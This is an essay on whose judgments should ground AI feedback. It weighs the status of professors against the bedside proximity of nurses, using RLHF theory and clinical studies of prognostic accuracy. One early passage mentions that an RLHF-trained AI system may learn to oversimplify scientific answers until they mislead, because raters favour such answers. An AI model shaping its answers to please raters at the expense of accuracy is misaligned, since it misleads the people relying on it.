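# Status versus proximity: whose judgments should ground AI feedback

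## What it means to ground AI feedback in someone's judgment

Companies train and grade AI systems against human judgments. People label examples, pick the better of two answers or write what a good answer must contain, and the system learns to produce what those people approve of. AI feedback means human judgments used this way, and raters are the people who supply them. Since raters disagree, someone has to decide whose judgments count.

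Suppose a hospital tries out an AI system that answers questions about its patients. A junior doctor enters the notes on a man who had bowel surgery three days ago and asks whether he is likely to get worse overnight. The system answers that he is stable and needs only routine checks. A professor of medicine could grade that answer. She has published on complications after surgery and colleagues defer to her, but she would be working from the notes. The ward nurse, who has no publications, could also grade it. She has checked on this man every two hours and has seen several hundred patients like him go home or to intensive care. If the two disagree, the grade the developers keep will shape the system's answer about the next patient.

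### Where human judgment enters

The simplest way for someone's judgment to enter a model is through labels, the answers attached to training examples. If the professor reads five thousand old charts and marks each one "high risk" or "low risk", a model trained on those labels will learn to reproduce them, including her mistakes.

Raters can also compare answers. The nurse reads two, picks the better one, and the developers collect thousands of such choices. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) break into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, people assess the system's outputs. The developers then train a reward model on those assessments to predict how a person would score a new output. Finally, they adjust the AI system until its outputs score well with the reward model.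 By that last step, no human reads most of the answers, but the reward model still applies the raters' preferences. González Barman and colleagues warn that if raters like short, simple answers to scientific questions, the system may learn to simplify so much that it misleads people.

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading an answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces a move from single overall scores to rubrics, the most detailed of which consist of yes-or-no items. For the surgical patient, an item might be "mentions the rising heart rate". Developers now use rubrics for training as well as grading. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubric scores as the training signal and improved results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, by up to 31% relative to training on a model's single overall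 ratings. Whoever writes the rubric therefore steers the training without reading any answers.

The grading is often done by an AI judge, a model that scores other models' answers and is tuned to agree with chosen humans. The tuning matters. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave several general models the published rubrics from earlier medical studies and compared their scores with the physicians'. On one set of diagnostic cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 matched the physicians on fewer than a third of responses, while Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them on 68%. The rubrics therefore left a lot to the judgment of whoever applied them. The researchers then tuned a much smaller model on physicians' scores, using between 2 and 46 cases per task. On published case conferences, its agreement with the physicians rose from 82% to 92%, the same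 rate at which the physicians agreed with one another.

Agreement here means agreement with a particular panel of eleven physicians, who supplied all the scores. Buckley and colleagues ask whether the standard should come from average physicians or outstanding ones, generalists or subspecialists, and they point out that a researcher could "swap out" one panel's preferences for another's by retuning the judge. They also suspect that their judge picked up some leniency from the physician it learned from.

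Changing the panel can change the grade a good deal. In *Evaluation of the reliability and risks of ChatGPT-4o*, 32 general paediatricians and 32 specialists in children's lungs rated the same ten AI answers about cough. The median ratings for danger were 3.30 from the generalists and 4.85 from the specialists. In *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages*, English, Laughlin and colleagues (2024) surveyed staff at nine clinics where GPT-4 drafted replies to patients. Eight of 12 nurses saw minimal risk of incorrect information, compared with 12 of 43 physicians and advanced practice clinicians. English and colleagues say the physicians and advanced practice clinicians may have received harder messages. Both studies collected opinions and had no later events to check them against, so a developer can't use them to decide which group to believe.

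### Status, proximity and track record

The professor has status, meaning standing in a field as others see it, through rank, credentials, publications or fame. The nurse has proximity, meaning frequent, direct observation of the cases in question and of how they turn out. Because proximity includes seeing outcomes, a nurse who sends patients to intensive care and never hears what became of them has less of it than you would expect from her hours.

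A track record is a person's measured accuracy on earlier questions of the same kind. People tend to substitute status or long service for a track record, although reputation has predicted accuracy poorly among scientists.

A person can also have both status and proximity, like a senior surgeon who follows up every patient for a year, or little of either, like a ward clerk in the first week of the job. A study comparing the accuracy of nurses and doctors therefore doesn't compare proximity with status unless it also accounts for who saw which patients, and for how long.

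The economist Robin Hanson draws a related distinction between experts and elites on the blog Overcoming Bias. *Yet More Elites Vs Experts* defines experts as the people who "know and do the most" on a particular topic, and elites as the people of highest status. Elites determine that status through gossip, forming a consensus that weighs wealth, intelligence, achievement, celebrity and other traits. The same person can play both roles. Hanson observes in another post that conference speakers keep to what they know when giving a talk but opine on whatever comes up when on a panel, and that audiences prefer the panels. *Elite Confidence*, a later post, quotes the writer Rob Henderson on how others judge experts by whether their work holds up and elites by how impressive they are.

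Hanson's evidence is anecdotal (columnists versus reporters, advisers versus directors), and he allows that elite habits may be useful for things like managing alliances. Still, the distinction helps identify a mistake that developers could easily make. The professor is an expert when she grades an answer about surgical complications. If the developers then ask her about wound dressings, which she last changed twenty years ago, her opinion carries the same weight even though she knows much less about the subject. But Hanson's word "expert" doesn't distinguish the professor's knowledge of the literature from the nurse's knowledge of the patient.

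A commenter on Hanson's post objected that accuracy can't be compared across fields, since some questions are far harder than others and an inventor who has failed 99 times may still be worth backing on the hundredth attempt. The objection is fair, and it is why a track record has to come from questions of the same kind.

González Barman and colleagues would rather consult several levels of a hierarchy than choose between its top and bottom. They argue that a firm learns its strengths and weaknesses more reliably this way than from top management alone, because no one member knows everything. That seems right as advice on finding blind spots, but it doesn't settle whose grade to keep when the professor and the nurse disagree about one man on one night.

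### What the rater is there to do

Whether accuracy is the right test depends on the job developers give the rater. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three such jobs: extension, evidence and authority. Coyne means them to cover any method that trains on human preferences, including those that skip the reward model.

In the extension role, raters apply the designers' views to cases that the designers have no time to look at. The designers can overrule any rating that differs from what they would have decided. In the evidence role, a rating is a reason to believe something, and designers who disagree with it should take it into account. It may be evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about what a community thinks, such as whether its members find an expression offensive. In the authority role, raters decide,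 roughly as a small legislature drawn from the public would. Their ratings are binding because of who the raters are, and need not be evidence of anything.

| Role | Whom to choose | How to check the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' own answers |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Agreement among raters |
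| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Neither of these; disagreement is part of the finding |
| Authority | A random, representative selection of the public | Neither of these; raters set the standard |

A single answer about the surgical patient can involve several of these roles. Whether he will get worse tonight is a question of fact. The choice between a warm and a neutral tone is mostly up to the company. Reasonable people will keep disagreeing about whether such a system should ever advise stopping treatment, and on that question Coyne's reasoning points to the public or the designers. Coyne therefore recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and recruiting raters differently for each.

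Raters should be chosen for predictive accuracy only in the evidence role. The nurse may predict deterioration better than anyone else in the building, but that gives the developers no reason to prefer her ratings of tone, where the target is the company's taste. It also doesn't entitle her to more votes than anyone else on a question the public should decide, because a vote for the losing side is not a mistaken prediction. Even in the evidence role, when the question is what a community finds offensive, raters should be chosen for how accurately they predict that community's judgments.

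Coyne allows an exception when what the designers want is for the system to get the facts right. The selection rule for the extension role is then the same as for the evidence role, and the designers should look for people who track the facts rather than people who think like them. Evidence and authority can also combine, as in a jury, whose verdict people accept partly because juries tend to get things right and partly because of how the court picked the jurors. Extension can't be combined with authority, because a developer who removes raters for disagreeing with staff takes away the independence that gave the raters their authority.

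Practice is muddled and varies between companies. OpenAI screened raters for agreement with its researchers, while Anthropic mostly did not. Coyne's sharpest worry is that a company may not be candid about its role. It may present its raters as independent experts while keeping control of their judgments through screening and instructions, and so appear to have handed over responsibility that it retains.

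For questions of fact, Coyne advises choosing raters by their epistemic standing, which can come from first-hand knowledge, testimony or expertise. Both the nurse and the professor could qualify. Agreement among raters doesn't show which of the two to choose, since a panel can agree and be wrong.

### When experience turns into skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about when a professional's judgment deserves trust, but found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent his career studying experts' errors, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose quick decisions turned out well. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), sets two conditions. The environment must be regular, with stable links between cues a person could notice and what happens next. The person must also have the chance to learn those links through long practice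 and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions, because infection gives early signs and the nurse soon learns whether she was right. In a 1993 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, nurses detected life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. When the researchers asked them about particular incidents, the researchers identified a set of cues the nurses had used. Some of these cues were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

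Quick feedback alone doesn't make a person's judgment accurate. A stock trader who watches prices all day gets quick feedback, but publicly available cues to a share's future hardly exist, because the price already reflects them. Reliable cues aren't enough either. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had every opportunity to learn and still let a player's looks sway them. So proximity gives a person a chance to become accurate, but some people don't take it.

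A professional may also be skilled at some tasks and not others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the rule rather than the exception. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable and poor at spotting fraud. An earlier researcher listed nurses and physicians among both the professions that judge well and those that judge badly, depending on the activity. The professor could be excellent at diagnosing a disease but mediocre at predicting which patients will return within a month, if nobody tells her which ones did.

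Asking raters how sure they are won't show whose judgments are accurate. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt certain how each would do. He continued to feel certain even after figures from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity.

Status has some value here. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually lack a measure of performance, so they find experts by asking colleagues. A firefighter who says the fire would have spread less under another captain has watched both captains work. Reputation among people who see the results is probably more informative than reputation among people who read the publications, though only measurement can show how much.

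### Measuring accuracy

Measuring accuracy requires an outcome, meaning a record of what later happened that doesn't depend on what anyone predicted. In a hypothetical ward of 200 patients, a nurse names each evening the patients she expects to get markedly worse within a day, and the next evening someone else records which patients did.

| | Got worse | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse said "worse" | 12 | 18 | 30 |
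| Nurse said "fine" | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

She was right about 174 of 200 patients, or 87%, but a clerk who says "fine" about every patient would score 90%. When most patients do well, scoring people by their share of correct answers rewards them for never predicting a bad outcome.

The likelihood ratio avoids this problem. It is the factor by which a prediction multiplies the odds of the outcome, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The nurse named 12 of the 20 patients who got worse (60%, her sensitivity) and 18 of the 180 who did not (10%, her false-positive rate). Her prediction of "worse" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 60/10, or 6. The odds before she spoke were 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 6 gives 6 to 9, which is a probability of 6/15, or 40%. *A Risk-Scoring Model for the Prediction of Endometrial Cancer* applies the same rule. The result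 matches the table, where 12 of the 30 patients she named got worse.

The C statistic measures how well a person ranks patients. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the usual definition, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome was given a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Studies with yes-or-no outcomes often report the same number as the AUROC. The ward has 20 × 180 = 3,600 such pairs. The nurse ranked 12 × 162 = 1,944 of them correctly and 8 × 18 = 144 wrongly. In the other 1,512 she said the same about both patients, and each tie counts as half. Her C statistic is therefore (1,944 + 756) / 3,600 = 0.75. The clerk who always says "fine" gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

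Neither number determines how many false alarms are worth one early warning. That depends on how much harm results from missing a patient and how many alarms a night doctor can answer, so even a question of fact involves some value judgment.

Both numbers also depend on the assumption that the prediction did not affect the patients' outcomes. An outcome is contaminated when the predictor, or someone acting on the prediction, helped cause it. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who repeatedly sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the people he expected to fall ill.

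On the invented ward, suppose the nurse calls a doctor whenever she is worried, and treatment saves 6 of the 12 patients she was right about. Those 6 now count as false alarms, so her likelihood ratio falls from 6 to about 3.3 and her C statistic from 0.75 to 0.65, although she judged as well as before. Suppose instead that staff assume the patients she names are hopeless and withhold treatment, so that 9 of the 18 who would have been fine get worse. Her likelihood ratio then rises to nearly 14 and her C statistic to 0.84.

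*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows the same thing for statistical models. In its hypothetical case, a hospital gives radiotherapy only to the dying cancer patients who a model predicts will live longest. The patients it turns away have fast-growing tumours, which respond best to radiation, so they die sooner than they would have with treatment. The model still separates long survivors from short ones as well as before. A good C statistic after deployment can therefore accompany either harm or benefit, and one has to know how the hospital treated patients before it used the model to tell which.

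A ward study can guard against this by keeping raters' written predictions hidden from everyone treating the patient. That is much harder with coma patients, because the prediction is part of the decision whether to withdraw life support. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens when doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support because of it. The patient dies, the prediction is recorded as correct, and nobody can find out whether the patient would have woken.

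## Doctors and nurses predicting how patients will fare

Intensive care and palliative care are good places to compare doctors' predictions with nurses', because many patients die within months and their dates of death are indisputable. The most detailed comparison comes from a study of five intensive care units in Philadelphia, with Michael Detsky as lead author and Scott Halpern as senior author. Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, announced the results in 2017.

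### Six questions about 303 patients

Detsky's team enrolled 303 patients who had spent three to six days in intensive care and had needed a ventilator, drugs to support their blood pressure, or both. For each patient, the attending physician (the senior doctor in charge) and the bedside nurse answered six yes-or-no questions. They predicted whether the patient would leave hospital alive, be alive in six months, and be back in the same home by then. They also predicted whether the patient, if alive in six months, would be able to use the toilet alone, climb ten stairs and think clearly. The 47 physicians and 128 nurses rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. Six months later, a research assistant who didn't know the predictions contacted the survivors or their families. The team lost track of four patients.

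| Outcome | How common | C statistic, doctors | C statistic, nurses | Likelihood ratio, doctors | Likelihood ratio, nurses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 23% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Died within six months | 43% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Not back home | 53% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Can't use the toilet alone | 18% | 0.72 | 0.70 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Can't climb ten stairs | 29% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
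| Can't think clearly | 38% | 0.61 | 0.55 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

Doctors and nurses were equally good at predicting death in hospital. Doctors were better at predicting death within six months, and this was the only one of the six differences in C statistic that was statistically significant (P = .02). This is fairly weak evidence, since six comparisons have up to about an 11% chance of producing at least one such result by luck. Neither group was good at predicting whether patients would think clearly, and the nurses' predictions were no better than guessing.

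Within six months, 43% of the patients died, so before any prediction a patient's odds of dying were 43 to 57, or about 0.75. A doctor's prediction of death multiplies those odds by 5.91, to about 4.5, which is a probability of 82%. A nurse's prediction of death multiplies them by 4.23, which gives 76%. A prediction of survival lowers the probability of death to 24% if the doctor makes it and 30% if the nurse does. The doctor's prediction is more informative, but few families would decide differently at 82% than at 76%.

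For predictions about using the toilet, doctors and nurses had almost equal C statistics but very different likelihood ratios. These ratios imply that doctors identified about 54% of the patients who would need help and raised false alarms about 9% of the rest, while nurses identified about 64% and raised false alarms about 24%. The nurses were more pessimistic, and whether that makes them worse raters depends on how serious a false alarm is.

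Confidence made a large difference to accuracy. When doctors were confident about six-month survival (a 4 or 5 on the scale), the likelihood ratio of a predicted death rose to 33 and their C statistic to 0.90. For confident nurses, the figures were 9.9 and 0.77. When the doctor and nurse agreed and were both confident, the likelihood ratio was about 40. That estimate is based on only 66 patients, of whom 17 died, and its 95% confidence interval is 6 to 284. Halpern advised doctors to consider how confident they are and whether the nurse agrees before they talk to a family.

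In Philadelphia, confidence helped to identify the better predictions within each group, which seems to conflict with Kahneman's experience of feeling certain about worthless predictions. But confidence would not have helped anyone choose between the groups. Nurses were confident about as often as doctors (44% to 57% of the time, depending on the question, against 41% to 55% for doctors), even though they were less accurate about six-month survival. Confidence also did little to identify the better predictions of whether patients would think clearly. A developer could keep only the labels on which a doctor and a nurse confidently agree, but that would discard at least two thirds of the cases, and the rest would probably be the easy ones.

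Detsky's team also built statistical models from patients' characteristics and the severity of their illness. Adding the clinicians' predictions and confidence ratings made the models significantly better at ranking patients by their risk of dying in hospital, dying within six months and not returning home. The clinicians had evidently noticed things that the models' variables left out. Because the team added the doctors' and nurses' predictions at the same time, the result doesn't show how much the nurses' predictions add to the doctors'.

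### Who had spent more time with the patient

The doctors had known the patients for more days than the nurses had, so their narrow advantage in these results may not show that status matters more than proximity. The study required attending physicians to have been in charge of the patient for at least two days, while nurses needed only one. The nurses made 65% of their predictions on their first day with the patient. About 69% of the doctors' predictions came after three days or more, compared with 8% of the nurses'.

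Nurses see a patient far more often within a day than doctors do, so a nurse may observe a patient more in one shift than a doctor does in several days of ward rounds. The team didn't record hours of observation, so it is unclear which group had watched the patients more. The groups also differed in experience. The nurses' median age was 29 and the doctors' was 41, and two thirds of the nurses had graduated less than ten years earlier, compared with 5 of the 47 doctors.

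Both groups also lacked feedback on some of the questions. Intensive care staff see who dies on the unit, but they probably seldom hear how a patient is managing at home six months later. If accuracy depended only on feedback, both groups should have been best at predicting death in hospital. The nurses' likelihood ratio was highest for that outcome, but the doctors did better on death within six months. Perhaps a doctor's knowledge of how a disease usually progresses makes up for some of the missing feedback.

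### Predictions that affect treatment

In intensive care, a doctor's prediction can affect the outcome, because doctors advise on whether to continue life support. In *Clinician predictions of intensive care unit mortality*, Rocker, Cook and colleagues (2004) followed 851 patients on ventilators at 15 hospitals and asked the doctor and the nurse every day how likely the patient was to survive their stay in the unit. A doctor's estimate of survival below 10% predicted death even after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patient was, but a nurse's did not.

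That result doesn't clearly favor the doctors, because staff also withdrew ventilators, blood-pressure drugs and dialysis more often when a doctor had given an estimate that low. The doctors may have seen something the nurses missed, their pessimism may have led to some of the deaths, or both.

Detsky's team thought this problem was small in Philadelphia. The doctors had predicted only 29 of the 69 deaths in hospital, so most of those deaths can't have followed from a doctor's expectation of them. The team also suggested that six-month outcomes are less exposed to the problem, but more than half of the deaths within six months happened in hospital, which weakens that argument. Still, contamination should help doctors most in predicting death in hospital, and there they only tied with the nurses. Either the effect was small, or the nurses would have outperformed the doctors without it.

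### Rank and experience in other intensive care units

In an earlier study, how well nurses did relative to doctors depended on which doctors they were compared with. *Comparison of outcome predictions made by physicians, by nurses* (2001) compared how well emergency doctors, intensive care doctors and intensive care nurses predicted the survival of patients entering an intensive care unit in 1995. The nurses did about as well as the emergency doctors, and the intensive care doctors did better than either. All three groups beat a standard statistical model. The paper concludes that nurses predict survival as accurately as physicians, but its results support this only for the emergency doctors. The analysis covers just 85 of the 235 patients enrolled, and nurses were right about patients' later ability to function in only 52% of the cases followed up.

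Seniority among doctors has not made much difference. In *Subjective and objective survival prediction in mechanically ventilated critically ill patients*, Boeck, Pargger and colleagues (2023) studied 961 patients at five European centres. They asked a nurse, a junior doctor and an attending physician to estimate each patient's chance of surviving 28 days. The C statistics were 0.74 for nurses, 0.78 for junior doctors and 0.75 for attending physicians. Junior doctors predicted survival significantly better than nurses did, but attending physicians did not.

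All three groups were too pessimistic about the sickest patients. When staff put the chance of survival between 0 and 60%, actual survival was about 20 percentage points higher, so a patient given a 30% chance had about a 50% chance. The C statistic doesn't measure this error because it depends only on ranking, but a model trained on these estimates would reproduce it. Boeck and colleagues had no records of treatment withdrawal, and they point out that if some predictions caused deaths, staff were even more pessimistic than these figures show.

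Rank and training made little difference to predictions in the first hours after admission. In *The simple observational critical care studies*, Cox, Onrust and colleagues (2021) collected predictions for 827 Dutch patients within three hours of their arrival. The predictions came from physicians, nurses, and medical or nursing students who had examined the patient once and took no part in the care. For death in hospital, the C statistics were 0.61 for students, 0.62 for nurses and 0.68 for physicians, and the shares of correct answers did not differ significantly. Physicians answered for only 61% of the patients, which makes the comparison less certain. Counting how many of a patient's three raters expected death gave a C statistic of 0.70, slightly better than physicians alone.

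In a study from Shanghai, *Accuracy of physician and nurse predictions for 28-day prognosis in ICU*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that physicians were right 90.1% of the time, whatever their seniority, and nurses 64.4%. Nurses' accuracy rose from 52.7% among those with under five years in intensive care to 92.7% among those with over ten, but the latter group consisted of only three nurses. Only 15.1% of the patients died, so always predicting survival would have been right about 85% of the time. The physicians beat that baseline by about five points, and the least experienced nurses fell far below it, which means they predicted many deaths that did not occur. Only 15 of the unit's 60 nurses took part, and most of the others declined because they doubted that they could predict well.

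### Doctors who have known a patient for years

Knowing a patient longer should help a doctor judge how they will fare, but it could also make the doctor reluctant to see that they are dying. Christakis and Lamont (2000), in *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, studied this in five outpatient hospice programmes in Chicago. When a patient entered a hospice, the researchers telephoned the referring doctor and asked for a best guess at how long the patient would live. The doctors gave these guesses to the researchers, not the patients, so they had no reason to soften them. The analysis covers 343 doctors and 468 patients.

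Only 20% of the predictions came within a third of the patient's actual survival. Another 63% were too optimistic and 17% too pessimistic, and on average doctors predicted 5.3 times as long as the patient lived. A few extreme cases pull that average up. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (White, Reid and colleagues, 2016) lists the study's medians as 77 days predicted and 24 days lived, still a threefold error.

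Christakis and Lamont report that the better a doctor knew the patient, the more likely the doctor was to be wrong. In UChicago Medicine's announcement, *Doctors overestimate survival times for terminal patients* (2000), Christakis attributed this to attachment, saying that doctors don't want to believe a patient they know well will do badly. Julia Smith, a doctor who wrote a commentary on the paper, gave an example. She had been treating a woman in her sixties for advanced breast cancer when the woman came into hospital with bleeding. Smith was hopeful, and she didn't discuss resuscitation because she didn't want to frighten the woman. That night the woman went into shock and staff put her on a breathing tube in intensive care, which left her husband devastated and angry.

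Each extra year a doctor had known a patient raised the odds of an overly pessimistic prediction, relative to a correct one, by 12%. Recent contact was also associated with pessimism. Doctors who were too pessimistic had last examined the patient 7.5 days earlier on average, compared with 13.8 days for those who were too optimistic and 19.5 days for those who were right. Attachment is a plausible drawback of proximity, but it explains these results poorly because it should make doctors too optimistic. One possible explanation is that patients often enter a hospice during a crisis, as Smith notes, and a doctor who has just seen the crisis may think the patient is about to die.

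The sample may also hide the effect of attachment. Patients qualified for hospice care only if their estimated life expectancy was six months or less, so every doctor in the study had already accepted that the patient was dying. The study left out the doctors least able to accept it, because they would not have made the referral. For the doctors who did refer patients, the study supports the more modest claim that knowing one patient for a long time didn't improve their predictions and may have made them worse.

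Long practice did seem to help. After adjusting for other factors, Christakis and Lamont found that the quarter of doctors with the most years in practice had 63% lower odds of being too optimistic and 78% lower odds of being too pessimistic. Without those adjustments, they found no important difference by years in practice. Board certification, a formal mark of status, made no difference. A doctor sees many patients' outcomes over years of practice, but only one outcome from a long relationship with a single patient. Christakis and Lamont accordingly suggest asking an experienced doctor with no personal stake for a second opinion. The same reasoning would favour raters who have followed many similar cases to their outcomes but have no tie to the patient in question.

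### Which clinicians predict survival best

White and colleagues reviewed the palliative care literature up to 2015 and could not establish which clinicians predict most accurately. Of the 42 studies in their review, 17 compared different clinicians, and seven of those found no difference. The rest disagreed about who was more accurate. In one, oncologists and nurses were more accurate than general practitioners. In another, general practitioners seemed slightly better than hospital doctors. In a third, nurses and junior doctors were more accurate than both consultants and care assistants, so accuracy in that study didn't rise with rank.

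Nine of the 17 studies can't test proximity because they recorded little about the clinicians beyond their job titles. A 2013 study by Gwilliam and colleagues did record how long each clinician had known the patient and when they had last assessed them. Length of acquaintance made no difference to accuracy, but nurses who had assessed the patient within the past 24 hours were more accurate than nurses who had not. This is better evidence for proximity than any comparison of nurses with doctors, because the nurses had roughly the same training and job. However, nurses may have most often assessed the patients closest to death, whose outcomes are easier to predict.

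A larger study, *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival* (Stone, Chu and colleagues, 2022), has since put proximity to a harder test. It collected independent predictions from about 431 doctors and 777 nurses on 1,833 people with advanced cancer in England and Wales. The nurses had more contact with the patients and more experience. They had assessed 71% of the patients on the day of the prediction, compared with 53% for the doctors, and had never met 4.7%, compared with 13.3%. They had worked in palliative care for a median of six years, compared with three for the doctors.

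The doctors still did slightly better. Stone and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability of survival and the outcome (1 for survival, 0 for death), so lower is better. For survival to 60 days, the doctors scored 0.183 and the nurses 0.201. Someone who gave every patient the group's actual survival rate of 43% would have scored about 0.245. For survival to one week, the doctors scored 0.070 and the nurses 0.071. Both groups missed most of the patients who died within a week. Of those 251 patients, the doctors had predicted this for 94 and the nurses for 88.

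Newer reviews cover the Surprise Question, which asks clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within the next year. A 2017 review, *How accurate is the 'Surprise Question' at identifying patients*, gives C statistics of 0.735 for doctors and 0.632 for nurses. Both figures come from a single study, in which nurses answered the question for nearly five times as many patients as doctors did. A 2024 review by Gupta, Burgess and colleagues, *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, covered 56 groups of patients, totaling 68,829 people, and found a pooled accuracy of 71% across all types of clinician.

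Gupta and colleagues report that the question worked best with more experienced clinicians, but this may reflect caution rather than skill. In *Accuracy of the "Surprise Question" in Predicting Long-Term Mortality Among Older Patients*, a study of emergency departments, senior physicians identified 91% of the patients who died within a year and junior physicians identified 70%, but the senior physicians also raised more false alarms. The C statistic, which measures how well the answers separated patients who died from those who survived, was 0.69 for senior physicians, 0.70 for junior physicians and 0.69 for nurses.

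The time span of the prediction seems to matter more than the job title. White and colleagues describe one study in which nurses were better at predicting death within a day or two and doctors were better at three and six months. In another, of only 30 predictions, the hospice's auxiliary staff were the best at recognising that death was imminent, while doctors were the best when the patient first arrived. *Specialist palliative medicine physicians and nurses accuracy at predicting imminent death* reports a C statistic of 0.85 for nurses and 0.68 for doctors in predicting death within 72 hours. For the 27 patients both had assessed, the figures were 0.82 and 0.63, but with so few patients that gap could easily be luck (P = .13).

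These short-range studies are small, and Stone and colleagues' much larger one found a tie between doctors and nurses at one week. Still, the direction matches the Philadelphia results, where nurses predicted death in hospital as well as doctors did, but death within six months less well. This is probably because the signs of approaching death, such as a change in breathing or alertness, appear at the bedside over hours, while survival over months depends more on the course of the disease. If so, nurses should be best at predicting whether a patient will get worse within the next day.

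## Nurses' worry, and a warning system built on it

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota asked ward nurses to forecast over a much shorter period than the Philadelphia team's six months. In *The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019), nurses on two medical and two surgical units scored their worry about every patient at the start of each eight-hour shift, and again whenever it changed.

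### A five-point worry score

The scale runs from 0 to 4. A nurse who gives a 0 or 1 doesn't believe the patient is getting worse, while 2, 3 and 4 mark increasing certainty that the patient is. Nurses filled in paper forms and left them at the unit desk. The scores stayed out of the medical record, and the researchers didn't explicitly tell the doctors about them, though a nurse could mention a score on the phone.

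Over 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient on one shift), the nurses flagged 492 possible deteriorations. A case counted as flagged if the nurse scored it 3 or 4, or scored it 2 and asked a clinician to come to the bedside. Three reviewers read the record of each flagged case without seeing the score. They were a doctor from the relevant specialty, an experienced nurse and a clinician who knew the project, and none of them had met the patient. They were asked to confirm a case if the patient was getting significantly worse and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. At least two of the three confirmed 380 of the 492 cases, or 77%.

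Romero-Brufau and colleagues expected the nurse reviewers to sympathise with the worried nurse and the doctors to be harder to convince. But in the confirmed cases, the reviewing doctor dissented 33 times and the reviewing nurse 32 times. The reviewing doctor therefore agreed with the bedside nurse in at least 347 of the 492 cases.

Experience seemed to help. Reviewers confirmed 68% of the cases flagged by nurses with under a year's experience and 79% of those flagged by more experienced nurses (P = .04). That fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skill, since ward nurses watch patients closely and often learn within hours whether they were right. But the evidence is thin, because new nurses accounted for only 7% of the shifts and a nurse can raise her confirmation rate by flagging only the obvious cases.

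The researchers also compared the scores with transfers to intensive care over the next 24 hours. The likelihood ratio was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a score of 4 alone. These ratios are large, but most of the patients the nurses worried about stayed on the ward because transfers were rare. The researchers estimated that a patient's risk of transfer was 0.15% per day, or 2.6% for a patient with a score of 3 or 4. Those figures may be too low, since 76 transfers in 31,159 eight-hour shifts is about 0.7% per day. Even with that higher daily risk, a patient with a score of 3 or 4 would have only about a 12% risk of transfer.

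The C statistic for transfer was 0.92 or 0.96, depending on how the researchers grouped the scores. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) cites other ward research with lower C statistics. Nurses' worry alone had a C statistic of 0.81, and adding signs of worry to a score based on vital signs raised that score's C statistic from 0.86 to 0.91.

### Missed cases and worried phone calls

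The 77% measures how often a worried nurse was right, not how many deteriorations nurses missed, because the reviewers read only the cases that nurses had flagged. Some misses would still appear in the study as a transfer, a cardiac arrest or an emergency call, but, as Romero-Brufau and colleagues acknowledge, a patient who got worse unnoticed and then recovered on the ward would not.

For 611 patient-shifts in the study, the nurse in charge of the unit also scored the patient independently, and the two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. However, at the start of a shift, nurses gave only about 2% of patients a score of 2 or more, and two people who each flagged 2% of patients at random would agree about 96% of the time. The charge nurses may have scored a sicker group, in which agreement is harder, but the 93% is still weak evidence that two nurses notice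 the same things.

A more serious problem for the likelihood ratios is that worried nurses call for help, which can affect whether the patient is transferred. After a score rose to 3 or 4, the nurse called a clinician at least 97% of the time. Within 24 hours of a score of 4, there was a 63% chance of a call to the rapid response team, clinicians who specialise in patients who are suddenly getting worse. A call can lead to a transfer or get the patient treated early enough to avoid one. The study can't separate these effects, so the true likelihood ratio could be higher or lower than 17.8.

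The nurses' forms also recorded what happened after the call. Even when the score had risen to 4, a clinician came to the bedside in only 43% of cases. Some calls may have needed only an instruction over the phone, but the hospital still seems to have made too little use of its nurses' worry.

### From charting habits to a coloured icon

Nurses tend to check on patients and record more when they are worried, and an early warning system called CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) uses this habit. Researchers at Columbia University developed the system with partners in Boston and elsewhere.

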